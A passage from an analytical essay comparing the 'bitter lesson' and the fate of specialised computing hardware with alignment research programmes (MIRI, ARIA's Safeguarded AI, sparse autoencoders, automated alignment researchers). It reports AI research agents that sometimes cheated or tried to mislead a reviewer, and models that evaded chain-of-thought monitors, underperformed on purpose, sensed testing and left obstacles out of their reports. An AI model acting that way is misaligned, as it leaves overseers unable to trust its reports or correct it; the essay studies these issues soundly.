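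The cost of using general models has since fallen quickly. According to Breunig, OpenAI reportedly spent about $30,000 per task when its o3 model achieved a breakthrough score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, in December 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that a later Google model scored 98 per cent at $0.52 per task. These figures are for running a finished model, not training one. Brooks's complaint about training still stands, because few organizations can afford to build such models.

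### Language models and the knowledge in their data

Large language models learn from text that people wrote, so Brooks's point about labels applies even more strongly to them. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a presentation for the machine learning conference ICLR, asks whose knowledge the lesson is about. She accepts that statistical methods beat linguists' rules in the past, and quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's joke that his recognizer improved every time he fired a linguist. But Sutton was writing about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, so his argument doesn't cover knowledge that enters through the training data.

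Rogers thinks the comparison with chess and Go misled people. A game program can produce as many games as it needs, choose which positions to study, and always find out who won. Text exists only if somebody wrote it, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Models can generate more text, but Rogers replies that this only helps with form, such as what a summary looks like, and can't supply the facts that go in the summary.

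In the longer post that ICLR published under the same title, she compares current practice with the rule-writing of early AI. Developers now choose training data to raise scores on particular tests, which she sees as replacing hundreds of hand-written patterns with hundreds of examples of each pattern. This covers common patterns in language but misses rare ones, and developers do not know which ones.

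Her argument works against the claim that computation alone made language models succeed, but less well against Sutton's original claim. The builders of expert systems had to extract each rule from a specialist and write it in a form the program could use, while a language model's developers can use ordinary prose that already exists. ICOT was right that written human knowledge would be valuable to AI, but plain text was the form that worked, because learning programs could use it without anyone translating it into logic.

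Sutton is not sure that language models follow his lesson. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation but also put in "lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of methods that relied on human knowledge and lost. He points to AlphaZero, which improved on AlphaGo by learning without human knowledge of the game.

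Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience, noting that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning within known rules than to learning how the physical world behaves. He added that developers could always have started with human knowledge and scaled up afterwards, but that in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculated that this was because people get locked into the knowledge-based approach.

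Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, replies that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation, and that learning everything from scratch would mean something like running evolution again. Patel, in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors that work as Sutton proposes. They disagree about whether knowledge learned from text will eventually hinder progress, as hand-written knowledge did in chess and speech recognition. The Olympiad results show that it does not in mathematics, where a program can often check answers, but most real-world tasks offer no such check.

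Patel also asked whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems could do research themselves. The supply of researchers would then grow as fast as the supply of computing, so hand-crafted solutions might become worthwhile again. Sutton doubted that the question made sense, because by then someone would already have built the general intelligence that the research was for. But he also called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period, which need not apply to the next 70 years.

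## Alignment research built apart from mainstream machine learning

The founders of some alignment research, like the builders of Lisp and inference machines, judged the standard approach a poor fit for their problem. Instead of using mainstream machine learning, they built their own theory, tools or type of system. If the likeness holds, general methods should overtake this work as workstations overtook Symbolics' Lisp machines. No published work seems to compare these machines with alignment research, so the comparison is an inference from two separate histories.

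The closest published argument, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, starts from the bitter lesson but reaches a different conclusion. It accepts that general methods are probably the fastest way to more powerful AI, but adds that they reveal little about how the resulting systems work. It argues that the prospects for aligning AI that is smarter than people are poor without a "science of artificial minds". On that view, a specialised alignment approach could fall behind general methods and still be needed.

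In the KLIC experiment, an ordinary C compiler did as well as ICOT's special instructions. This suggests that an alignment approach has been overtaken in the same way if a general method now does its job at least as well. But research programmes also end because they fail at their own aims, run out of time or lose the conditions they depended on.

### Preference training, the mainstream method

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The model becomes good at continuing text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Given a question, it may write a list of similar questions instead of answering it. Preference training corrects this by using people's judgements of the model's behaviour.

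Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at DeepMind published the basic method in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They worked with simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two short clips and chose the better one, and the system learned to produce behaviour that people would choose. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour, and nobody had to define a backflip for it.

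OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in the InstructGPT paper of 2022. The procedure had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. The developers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
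3. The model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to earn higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model of step 1.

The reward model turns two scores into a prediction about which answer a person would prefer. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B,

```
P(A preferred to B)  =  e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))
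```

With scores of 2 and 1, the model predicts that 73 per cent of people would choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On this measure, a fairly small amount of human judgement improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But the method is still general in Sutton's sense, because the developers collected examples for the model to learn from instead of writing rules for good answers.

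Developers have since changed parts of the procedure. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, has a model make many of the comparisons using written principles. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a program to check answers and reward the correct ones.

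The main weakness of preference training is still that it rewards what the judges approve of, so a judge who cannot spot a mistake may reward it. In its survey of current methods, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) lists other limits: users can get around the training with cleverly worded prompts, further training can undo it, and it doesn't show why a model behaves as it does. The specialised approaches described below were all attempts to provide something that preference training does not.

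### MIRI's theory of agents

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, wanted a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent reasons. Standard theories describe an agent that is separate from its world and has unlimited time to think. A real AI system is part of the world, runs on limited hardware, and may have to reason about copies or successors of itself. The researchers thought developers could not trust a system smarter than themselves without understanding how an agent reasons under these conditions.

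For example, one of their results concerns two programs playing a game in which each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Each program can read the other's source code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Each program's cooperation therefore depends on the other's, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this apparent circularity. Under the theorem, if a logical system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S.

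Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. This reasoning can be formalized in the proof system, so the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, it can also prove S, so both programs cooperate. This version assumes the programs can search for proofs without limit. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a paper in which Andrew Critch extended the theorem to programs with limited resources.

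Results like this are exact, but they concern programs with explicit rules. A trained neural network is a huge set of numbers, and nobody can read a rule such as "cooperate if you find a proof" from it.

In 2017 MIRI began new projects that relied much more on hands-on programming. It was looking for new foundations for AI that would let people build systems they understood well enough to align. It kept most of this work confidential, so outsiders cannot judge the results, and the only account of how the programme went is MIRI's own.

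In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported limited progress in the research that MIRI's leaders had been most excited about, and said that they were looking for more promising paths. It quotes Nate Soares, the executive director, as saying that the 2017 research directions had "at this point, largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep their main efforts there.

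MIRI continued its mathematical work after that. The same summary of the year lists two pieces of theory as MIRI's most interesting public research. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe a situation as a table, with an agent's options along one side and the environment's along the other, so that one situation can be divided into agent and environment in several ways. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a way of reasoning for an agent whose hypotheses may all be wrong. MIRI also had some connection to mainstream machine learning. One of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, published a comparison of eleven proposals for using current machine learning to build safe advanced AI.

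MIRI later turned to policy and public communication. A reader who welcomed the change commented on the announcement, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, that as he understood the reasoning, AI capabilities were advancing so fast that nobody was likely to solve the technical problem in time, so AI development had to slow down unless alignment research could speed up. He also wondered whether staff probably hired for their technical knowledge could adapt to the new work.

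This case does not match the hardware history well. No general method took over the job of explaining how an advanced agent reasons, and preference training does not attempt it. The engineering programme may have faced the same competition as a Lisp machine, since AI built on new foundations would have had to keep up with mainstream models before anyone used it. But the reason Soares gave was lack of hope in the research itself, and the newsletter cited lack of concrete progress.

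John McCarthy's 1983 complaint about ICOT fits better. He said the programme needed discoveries that nobody could schedule. General progress did make this problem worse, because it shortened the time in which such discoveries would be useful.

### Guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's programme

A second group wanted proofs about AI systems in use. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed requiring developers of AI above some level of risk or capability to give enough evidence of its safety to justify high confidence. They compared this to the standards for critical infrastructure. They also argued that AI with safety guarantees could stay competitive with AI without them.

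David Dalrymple, known as davidad, was already setting up a programme on these lines at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created to fund ambitious research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding document, explains why he thought testing could not be enough. If evaluators put 1,000 randomly chosen prompts to a model and find no unsafe answer, the rate of unsafe answers is probably below about 0.3 per cent, but only for prompts of the same kind. Users will try other kinds, and they will build the model into larger systems that nobody tested. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that held for every plausible starting condition, including untested ones.

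His plan had three parts, and each used mainstream AI models:

1. AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and a specification of what counts as safe. For an electricity grid, the specification might limit the probability of a blackout.
2. AI systems would search for a proof that a particular controller met the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof.
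3. A training process would turn a powerful model into a controller that was simple enough for this kind of proof.

Dalrymple called the result a gatekeeper because it would let an AI system act only within the agreed limits. The proof would apply to the mathematical model of the grid, so the guarantee could be worthless if that model left something out. He therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models.

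He also quoted Sutton's essay to argue that people could not write down in advance the language for describing the world, "as the pioneers of good old-fashioned AI imagined". ARIA would instead build a framework in which people and AI systems could develop many such languages. His programme was thus less separate from mainstream AI than ICOT was from mainstream computing.

The aim was partly political. Dalrymple thought rival countries and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees, if the approach took less than 15 years to develop and yielded more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. He hoped successful demonstrations would persuade them that it could meet both conditions.

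ARIA backed the programme with £59 million and has since changed most of the plan:

| Part | Plan in 2024 | After the changes | ARIA's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organization to develop the AI capabilities the plan needed | ARIA cancelled it in November 2025 and moved the money to tools | General models would soon have many of these capabilities anyway |
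| Tools | A language and platform for models, specifications and proofs | A broader toolkit, also for checking software and hardware | AI writes software faster than people can check it |
| Applications | Grids, supply chains, clinical trials, telecommunications | Mainly cybersecurity | The need there is most urgent |
| Wider aim | Agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | A society that can better withstand AI risks | Agreement in time had become less likely |

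In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple describes how the machine learning part ended. ARIA was about to choose a team for the main phase, and he told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. The chief technology officer asked why they did not stop. Dalrymple pointed to measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. The last four or five leading models had all done better than he expected.

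His successor as director, Nora Ammann, cites a more recent example in the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that the model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line program for biologists by itself, work that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This is good evidence that general models can do long programming tasks, but weaker evidence that they can build sound models of an electricity grid or prove things about those models.

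The cancelled machine learning work is the part of these three cases that most resembles the special processors. Faster general products made a specialised one unattractive before it was ready, as happened to Symbolics's Ivory chip. But ARIA based its decision to cancel on a forecast. Nobody built the specialised AI and compared it with a general model, so there is no measurement like the one ICOT made with KLIC.

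The proofs survived, much as KL1 outlived its special hardware, and better general models made them more useful. Ammann's team expects AI agents to write proofs far larger than people could, and is designing tools for those agents. Current proof software stores text files for human readers. ARIA wants a database that holds programs and proofs as structured objects and checks each proof before storing a theorem. Every stored theorem would then be true, as long as the checker and its starting assumptions were sound.

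ARIA had a different reason for giving up the planned gatekeeper demonstrations in power grids and similar systems, since no better method of guaranteeing a grid's safety had appeared. It had assumed that dangerous general-purpose AI might not become openly available, in which case gatekeepers could offer a safer way to use it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the pace of progress had proved this assumption wrong.

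ARIA's current call, also on its *Safeguarded AI* page, invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each result. An earlier DARPA programme provides a precedent. According to Ammann, that programme's formally verified software, including an operating system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter.

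The remaining programme still depends on mainstream alignment, including preference training and its successors. A proof checker can reject a bad proof, but people have to trust that the specification, which AI systems will help to write, matches what they meant. Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will stay reasonably easy to steer until 2030. If they do not, ARIA's tools will be less useful.

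### Sparse autoencoders and how they work

The third approach studies the internal workings of mainstream models. While a language model processes text, each layer represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an activation. In Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, each list has 3,584 numbers. The model appears to represent many more than 3,584 concepts by giving each its own direction in the space of possible activations, so any single number contributes to many concepts and means little by itself.

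A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to separate the concepts. It rewrites an activation x as a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from z:

```
z   =  JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)
x'  =  z W_dec + b_dec
loss  =  |x − x'|²  +  λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)
```

JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few entries, and λ sets the balance between them. In one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, z has about 131,000 entries, about ten of which are active at a time.

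Researchers call each entry a feature, and many correspond to something a person can name. One might respond to baseball, another to errors in computer code. Automated tools label each feature based on the texts that activate it. Researchers can also set a feature to a high value and see how the model's writing changes, which they call steering. If some features stood for deception or harmful intentions, developers could in principle watch for them and lower their values.

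Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers cannot check directly whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found them. Until 2025 they mostly measured how well SAEs reconstructed the model's activations. In later tests, researchers checked whether SAEs did a practical job better than simpler methods.

### The tests against simple baselines

Wu and colleagues tested steering and concept detection on two sizes of Gemma 2, at two layers in each. They took 500 concepts for each layer from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept they had a language model write 144 training examples, half of them containing the concept. SAEs competed with several simpler methods:

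- Prompting, which just asks the model to bring in the concept, or asks another model whether a text contains it.
- Difference in means, which averages the activations for texts with the concept and for texts without it, and uses the difference between the averages as a direction.
- A linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the activation.
- LoRA, a cheap form of further training that adjusts a small add-on to the model.

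The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

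| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the best SAE feature for each concept, detection improved greatly, but it was only about as good as a method that counted the words in the text and used nothing from inside the model.

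In the steering results, the average score for prompting also rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for SAEs stayed at about 0.165. A larger model follows instructions better, so prompting improved with no extra work on steering. Two models from one family are a small sample, but of the three cases, this is the clearest sign of general progress overtaking a specialised method.

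Although the concepts came from SAE labels, Wu and colleagues thought the labels partly disadvantaged SAEs, because the automated labelling tools often described individual words and missed more abstract ideas.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied only detection, but much more thoroughly. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and compared probes that used SAE features with five standard methods that used the activations directly. They expected SAEs to help most where learning was hard, so they tried very few training examples, very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, and deliberately wrong labels. On eight tasks they also tested texts unlike the training data, such as texts in another language.

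With enough attempts some SAE would win by luck, so for most conditions they simulated a researcher who picks the method that scores best on held-out examples, and then measured that choice on new data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the methods. Under ordinary conditions the researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse with SAE probes available than without them. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or classes were unequal. With wrong labels and on the unfamiliar texts, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

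The follow-up post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those first reported. It also warns that newer SAEs reconstruct activations better but are not necessarily more useful, so the field has perhaps been improving the wrong measure.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than linear probes, which needed little compute and worked very well. Because of this and parallel work, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

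These results are persuasive partly because two of the researchers had reason to hope for better ones. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind study and the 113-task study, had helped to build Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for Gemma models. Because they worked on both, the two studies are not fully independent.

Later in 2025 the DeepMind team described a broader change in its approach, which it called pragmatic interpretability. The team had originally aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. It now starts from a problem that matters for safety, tries the simplest method first, and measures progress on a task that stands in for the real goal.

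### Replies from researchers who still use SAEs

Some researchers think the tests used SAEs badly. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that affect what the model writes. A feature can do one well and the other poorly. They calculate an output score for each feature and find that features with high scores steer much better. This may explain why using training examples to choose features improved detection in AxBench but not steering.

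Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute the weak results of SAE steering to poor feature labels. They collected posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each SAE feature with the tag it tracked best. With these labels, SAE steering of the larger Gemma model scored close to the LoRA result from AxBench but below prompting. The method also worked on a layer they had not used to develop it. Filtering by Arad and colleagues' output score helped only modestly.

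Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison favours SAEs because they kept at most the 50 best matches between features and tags for each forum, while AxBench tested 500 concepts sampled from existing labels. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but a developer who needs to control a particular behaviour cannot count on finding a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen are cautious about practical use, describing steering as "controlled damage" to the model that is less useful in a product than in research. They also think it a little unfair to compare SAEs with prompting, because developers train models to respond to prompts.

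That unfairness matters when judging how well SAEs represent concepts, but not to a developer choosing a method, because the training has already been paid for. Lisp machine makers could have made a similar complaint that other customers were paying to improve Intel's processors.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) reports that the usual statistical ways of choosing features for steering miss effective ones, because an SAE often splits one concept among several features. It proposes adding features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe. But if researchers need a probe to find the right SAE features, the SAE saves less work than researchers once hoped.

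Simpler methods were better at detecting and steering known concepts, so this case comes closest to the KLIC result. It differs because not all of the simpler methods were general. Prompting is a general method that improves as models grow, but linear probes are also specialised interpretability tools, though simpler ones that need less compute. Their advantage in detection did not come from scale.

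SAEs may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Wu and colleagues concede that the supervised methods, unlike SAEs, need a person to name the concept first. This could matter a great deal in a search for hidden goals, where the developers do not know what they are looking for, but there is little evidence that SAEs help with this. In an exercise in which investigators searched for a hidden objective in a model, semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was also a good baseline.

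## Whether general AI progress brings alignment with it

Ordinary processors became about 52 per cent faster each year whether or not anyone ran Lisp on them, and Lisp users benefited by moving their programs to new workstations. For alignment to benefit from general AI progress in the same way, models would have to become better aligned as developers made them more capable, or more capable models would have to make the remaining alignment work much easier.

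### Safety tests that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether the tests that developers use to measure safety really track general capability. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of ordinary ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to the same average and spread.
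2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the twelve tests on which the models differed most. This sum, which accounted for 71 per cent of the variation, became each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by their results on a safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks,

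```
correlation  =  1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))
```

Identical rankings give 100 per cent and reversed rankings give −100 per cent. If two lists rank four models in the same order except that the last two are swapped, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 80 per cent. Ren and colleagues also ranked the models by the computation used to train them, where they could find or estimate it. They scored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model.

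| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
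| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

The average correlation between tests of ordinary ability was 67.5 per cent, so the first three safety tests were no more distinct from capability than another ability test would be. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for developers presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

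The top half of the table supports the idea that alignment improves with scale, and the bottom half contradicts it. ETHICS and TruthfulQA mostly test knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy test how a model tends to behave. A model can identify a moral rule and still break it. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction, but warn against relying on it for a new test without measuring.

Preference training can't fully explain the sycophancy result, because the correlation was almost the same, at −65.6 per cent, among models that had not yet been trained to chat. But the models came from many developers, who varied the size, the data and the training together, so the figures can't show the effect of changing size alone. The figures are also old. The most capable models in the study were from the generation of Meta's Llama 3, and developers have since trained models specifically against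 sycophancy.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

General progress could also help indirectly, if capable models did the alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, starts from the observation that leading models now help to develop their successors, and asks whether they can do as much for the people trying to align them. A month earlier Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's training.)

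The broadest test so far came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix, one at a time. The ten included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and hallucination. For each failure the agents worked on a small open model with two to seven billion parameters:

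1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
2. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and wrote the training program.
3. A separate copy of Claude read the program and rejected it if it used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator scored the result on three to five public tests.
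5. The agents posted their results to a shared forum, read one another's, and started again.

For each test the evaluator worked out how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

```
closed  =  (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)
```

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

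The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. For each, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not seen, and the chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. When the agents optimized a single test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, whereas a faster processor sped up nearly every program.

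Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented and scored these ideas in the same way. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception and the humans 20 per cent.

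Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. The humans could not see their results and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raises it. The humans had about four ideas per failure. On three of the seven failures, none of those ideas both improved the test results and left the model's other abilities intact, though a second attempt might have fixed this. The KLIC experiment was a fairer comparison because both implementations had had time to improve.

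A comparison by Chen and colleagues is probably more informative. They started 30 new automated runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's opening suggestion gave no measurable benefit for failures with good tests.

The agents also cheated occasionally. A later check flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, the agent reran the same method hoping for a better score by chance, and in a few it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that future ones might.

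Chen and colleagues' title restricts their claim to well-characterized failures, which tests can score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect trouble in the rest of alignment research. Setting aside cases where AI researchers sabotage the work or simply fail, they worry about a research programme whose results look convincing but contain serious mistakes. They argue that much of alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so people and AI systems could miss the same errors and wrongly conclude that the next model is safe. Chen and colleagues accept this limit. They chose their ten failures partly because fixed tests could show whether a method worked, without relying on anyone's judgement.

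They also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, even with automated researchers. Half an hour of training was enough to try hundreds of ideas on small models. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each attempt to fix them would need long, expensive runs.

### Stronger models with mixed results

OpenAI's releases in late 2026 allow a more direct check. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, was the company's most capable model and, by OpenAI's account, better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. Astra was also harder to jailbreak and less likely to take destructive actions while using a computer.

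The same overview reports that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. It could underperform on purpose without being caught when testers told it to, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

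This makes the reported improvement harder to interpret, at least if the simulation relied on monitors of this kind. In a made-up example, suppose monitors caught nine out of ten of Sol's offences but only half of Astra's. If Astra then had half as many flags as Sol, it would have misbehaved nine-tenths as often, not half as often. The evasion appeared mostly when testers had asked for it, so the real improvement was probably closer to OpenAI's figure than in this example.

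General progress in AI can weaken a safety method that depended on how earlier models worked. Lisp had no such problem, because faster processors did not take away the type checks in a Lisp program, even though the designers of those processors mostly ignored Lisp. Some safety researchers saw another example of this weakening in Astra's design. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, a more efficient design in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so more reasoning can take place without appearing as text. The researchers feared that competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, but they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor.

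Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported at the end of September that OpenAI had abandoned a planned October release of its next model after internal tests found problems with safety, alignment and keeping to authorized tasks. The account is second-hand, and the tests may have been stricter than earlier ones, but the model was the successor to one that OpenAI had just called its most aligned.

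OpenAI then published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, covering two further models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to outside users that reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so capability had risen. The two models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI also found them easier to jailbreak and adjusted what they would refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

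Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, and that unchanged scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That is his interpretation, and eleven weeks is a short time to look for a trend. But even if the scores are taken at face value, OpenAI's models became more capable between September and November without becoming better aligned.

Successive releases, like the 26 models in the 2024 study, differ in too many ways to show what caused a change. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the starting model fixed, using an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. They had the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for it. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 per cent on an audit covering the ten failures,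 compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

A small amount of the right training could therefore make a model considerably better aligned without changing its size, and the model evidently needed that training. The 65 per cent figure probably makes this method look better than it is, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the audit that produced the figure, while Anthropic's own training had wider aims. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

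Another study, summarized on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Adding agents is one way to use more computation on a problem, so here more computation improved performance but worsened alignment. The study doesn't show whether using larger models has the same effect.

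While investigating the causes of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that one alignment failure, which it calls biased reasoning, had become less common across its released models. It suspects that changes to the training environments were responsible, and offers some evidence. If that is right, the improvement came from people working on the problem, and greater scale alone would not have produced it.

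### Timing a program and measuring alignment

A company choosing between a Symbolics machine and a Sun in 1988 could run its own program on both and time them, so it did not have to rely on published benchmarks.

Alignment has no such program. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers want to know how a model will behave in every situation it might meet, which they cannot test, so they rely on substitutes. OpenAI runs fixed sets of tests for known failures, observes models during training and in real use, and lets other AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. Fixed tests cover only failures that someone has thought of. Monitoring misses some failures, and its coverage depends on the work users give the model. Searching agents can find rare failures, but it is hard to estimate from their results how often those failures would occur.

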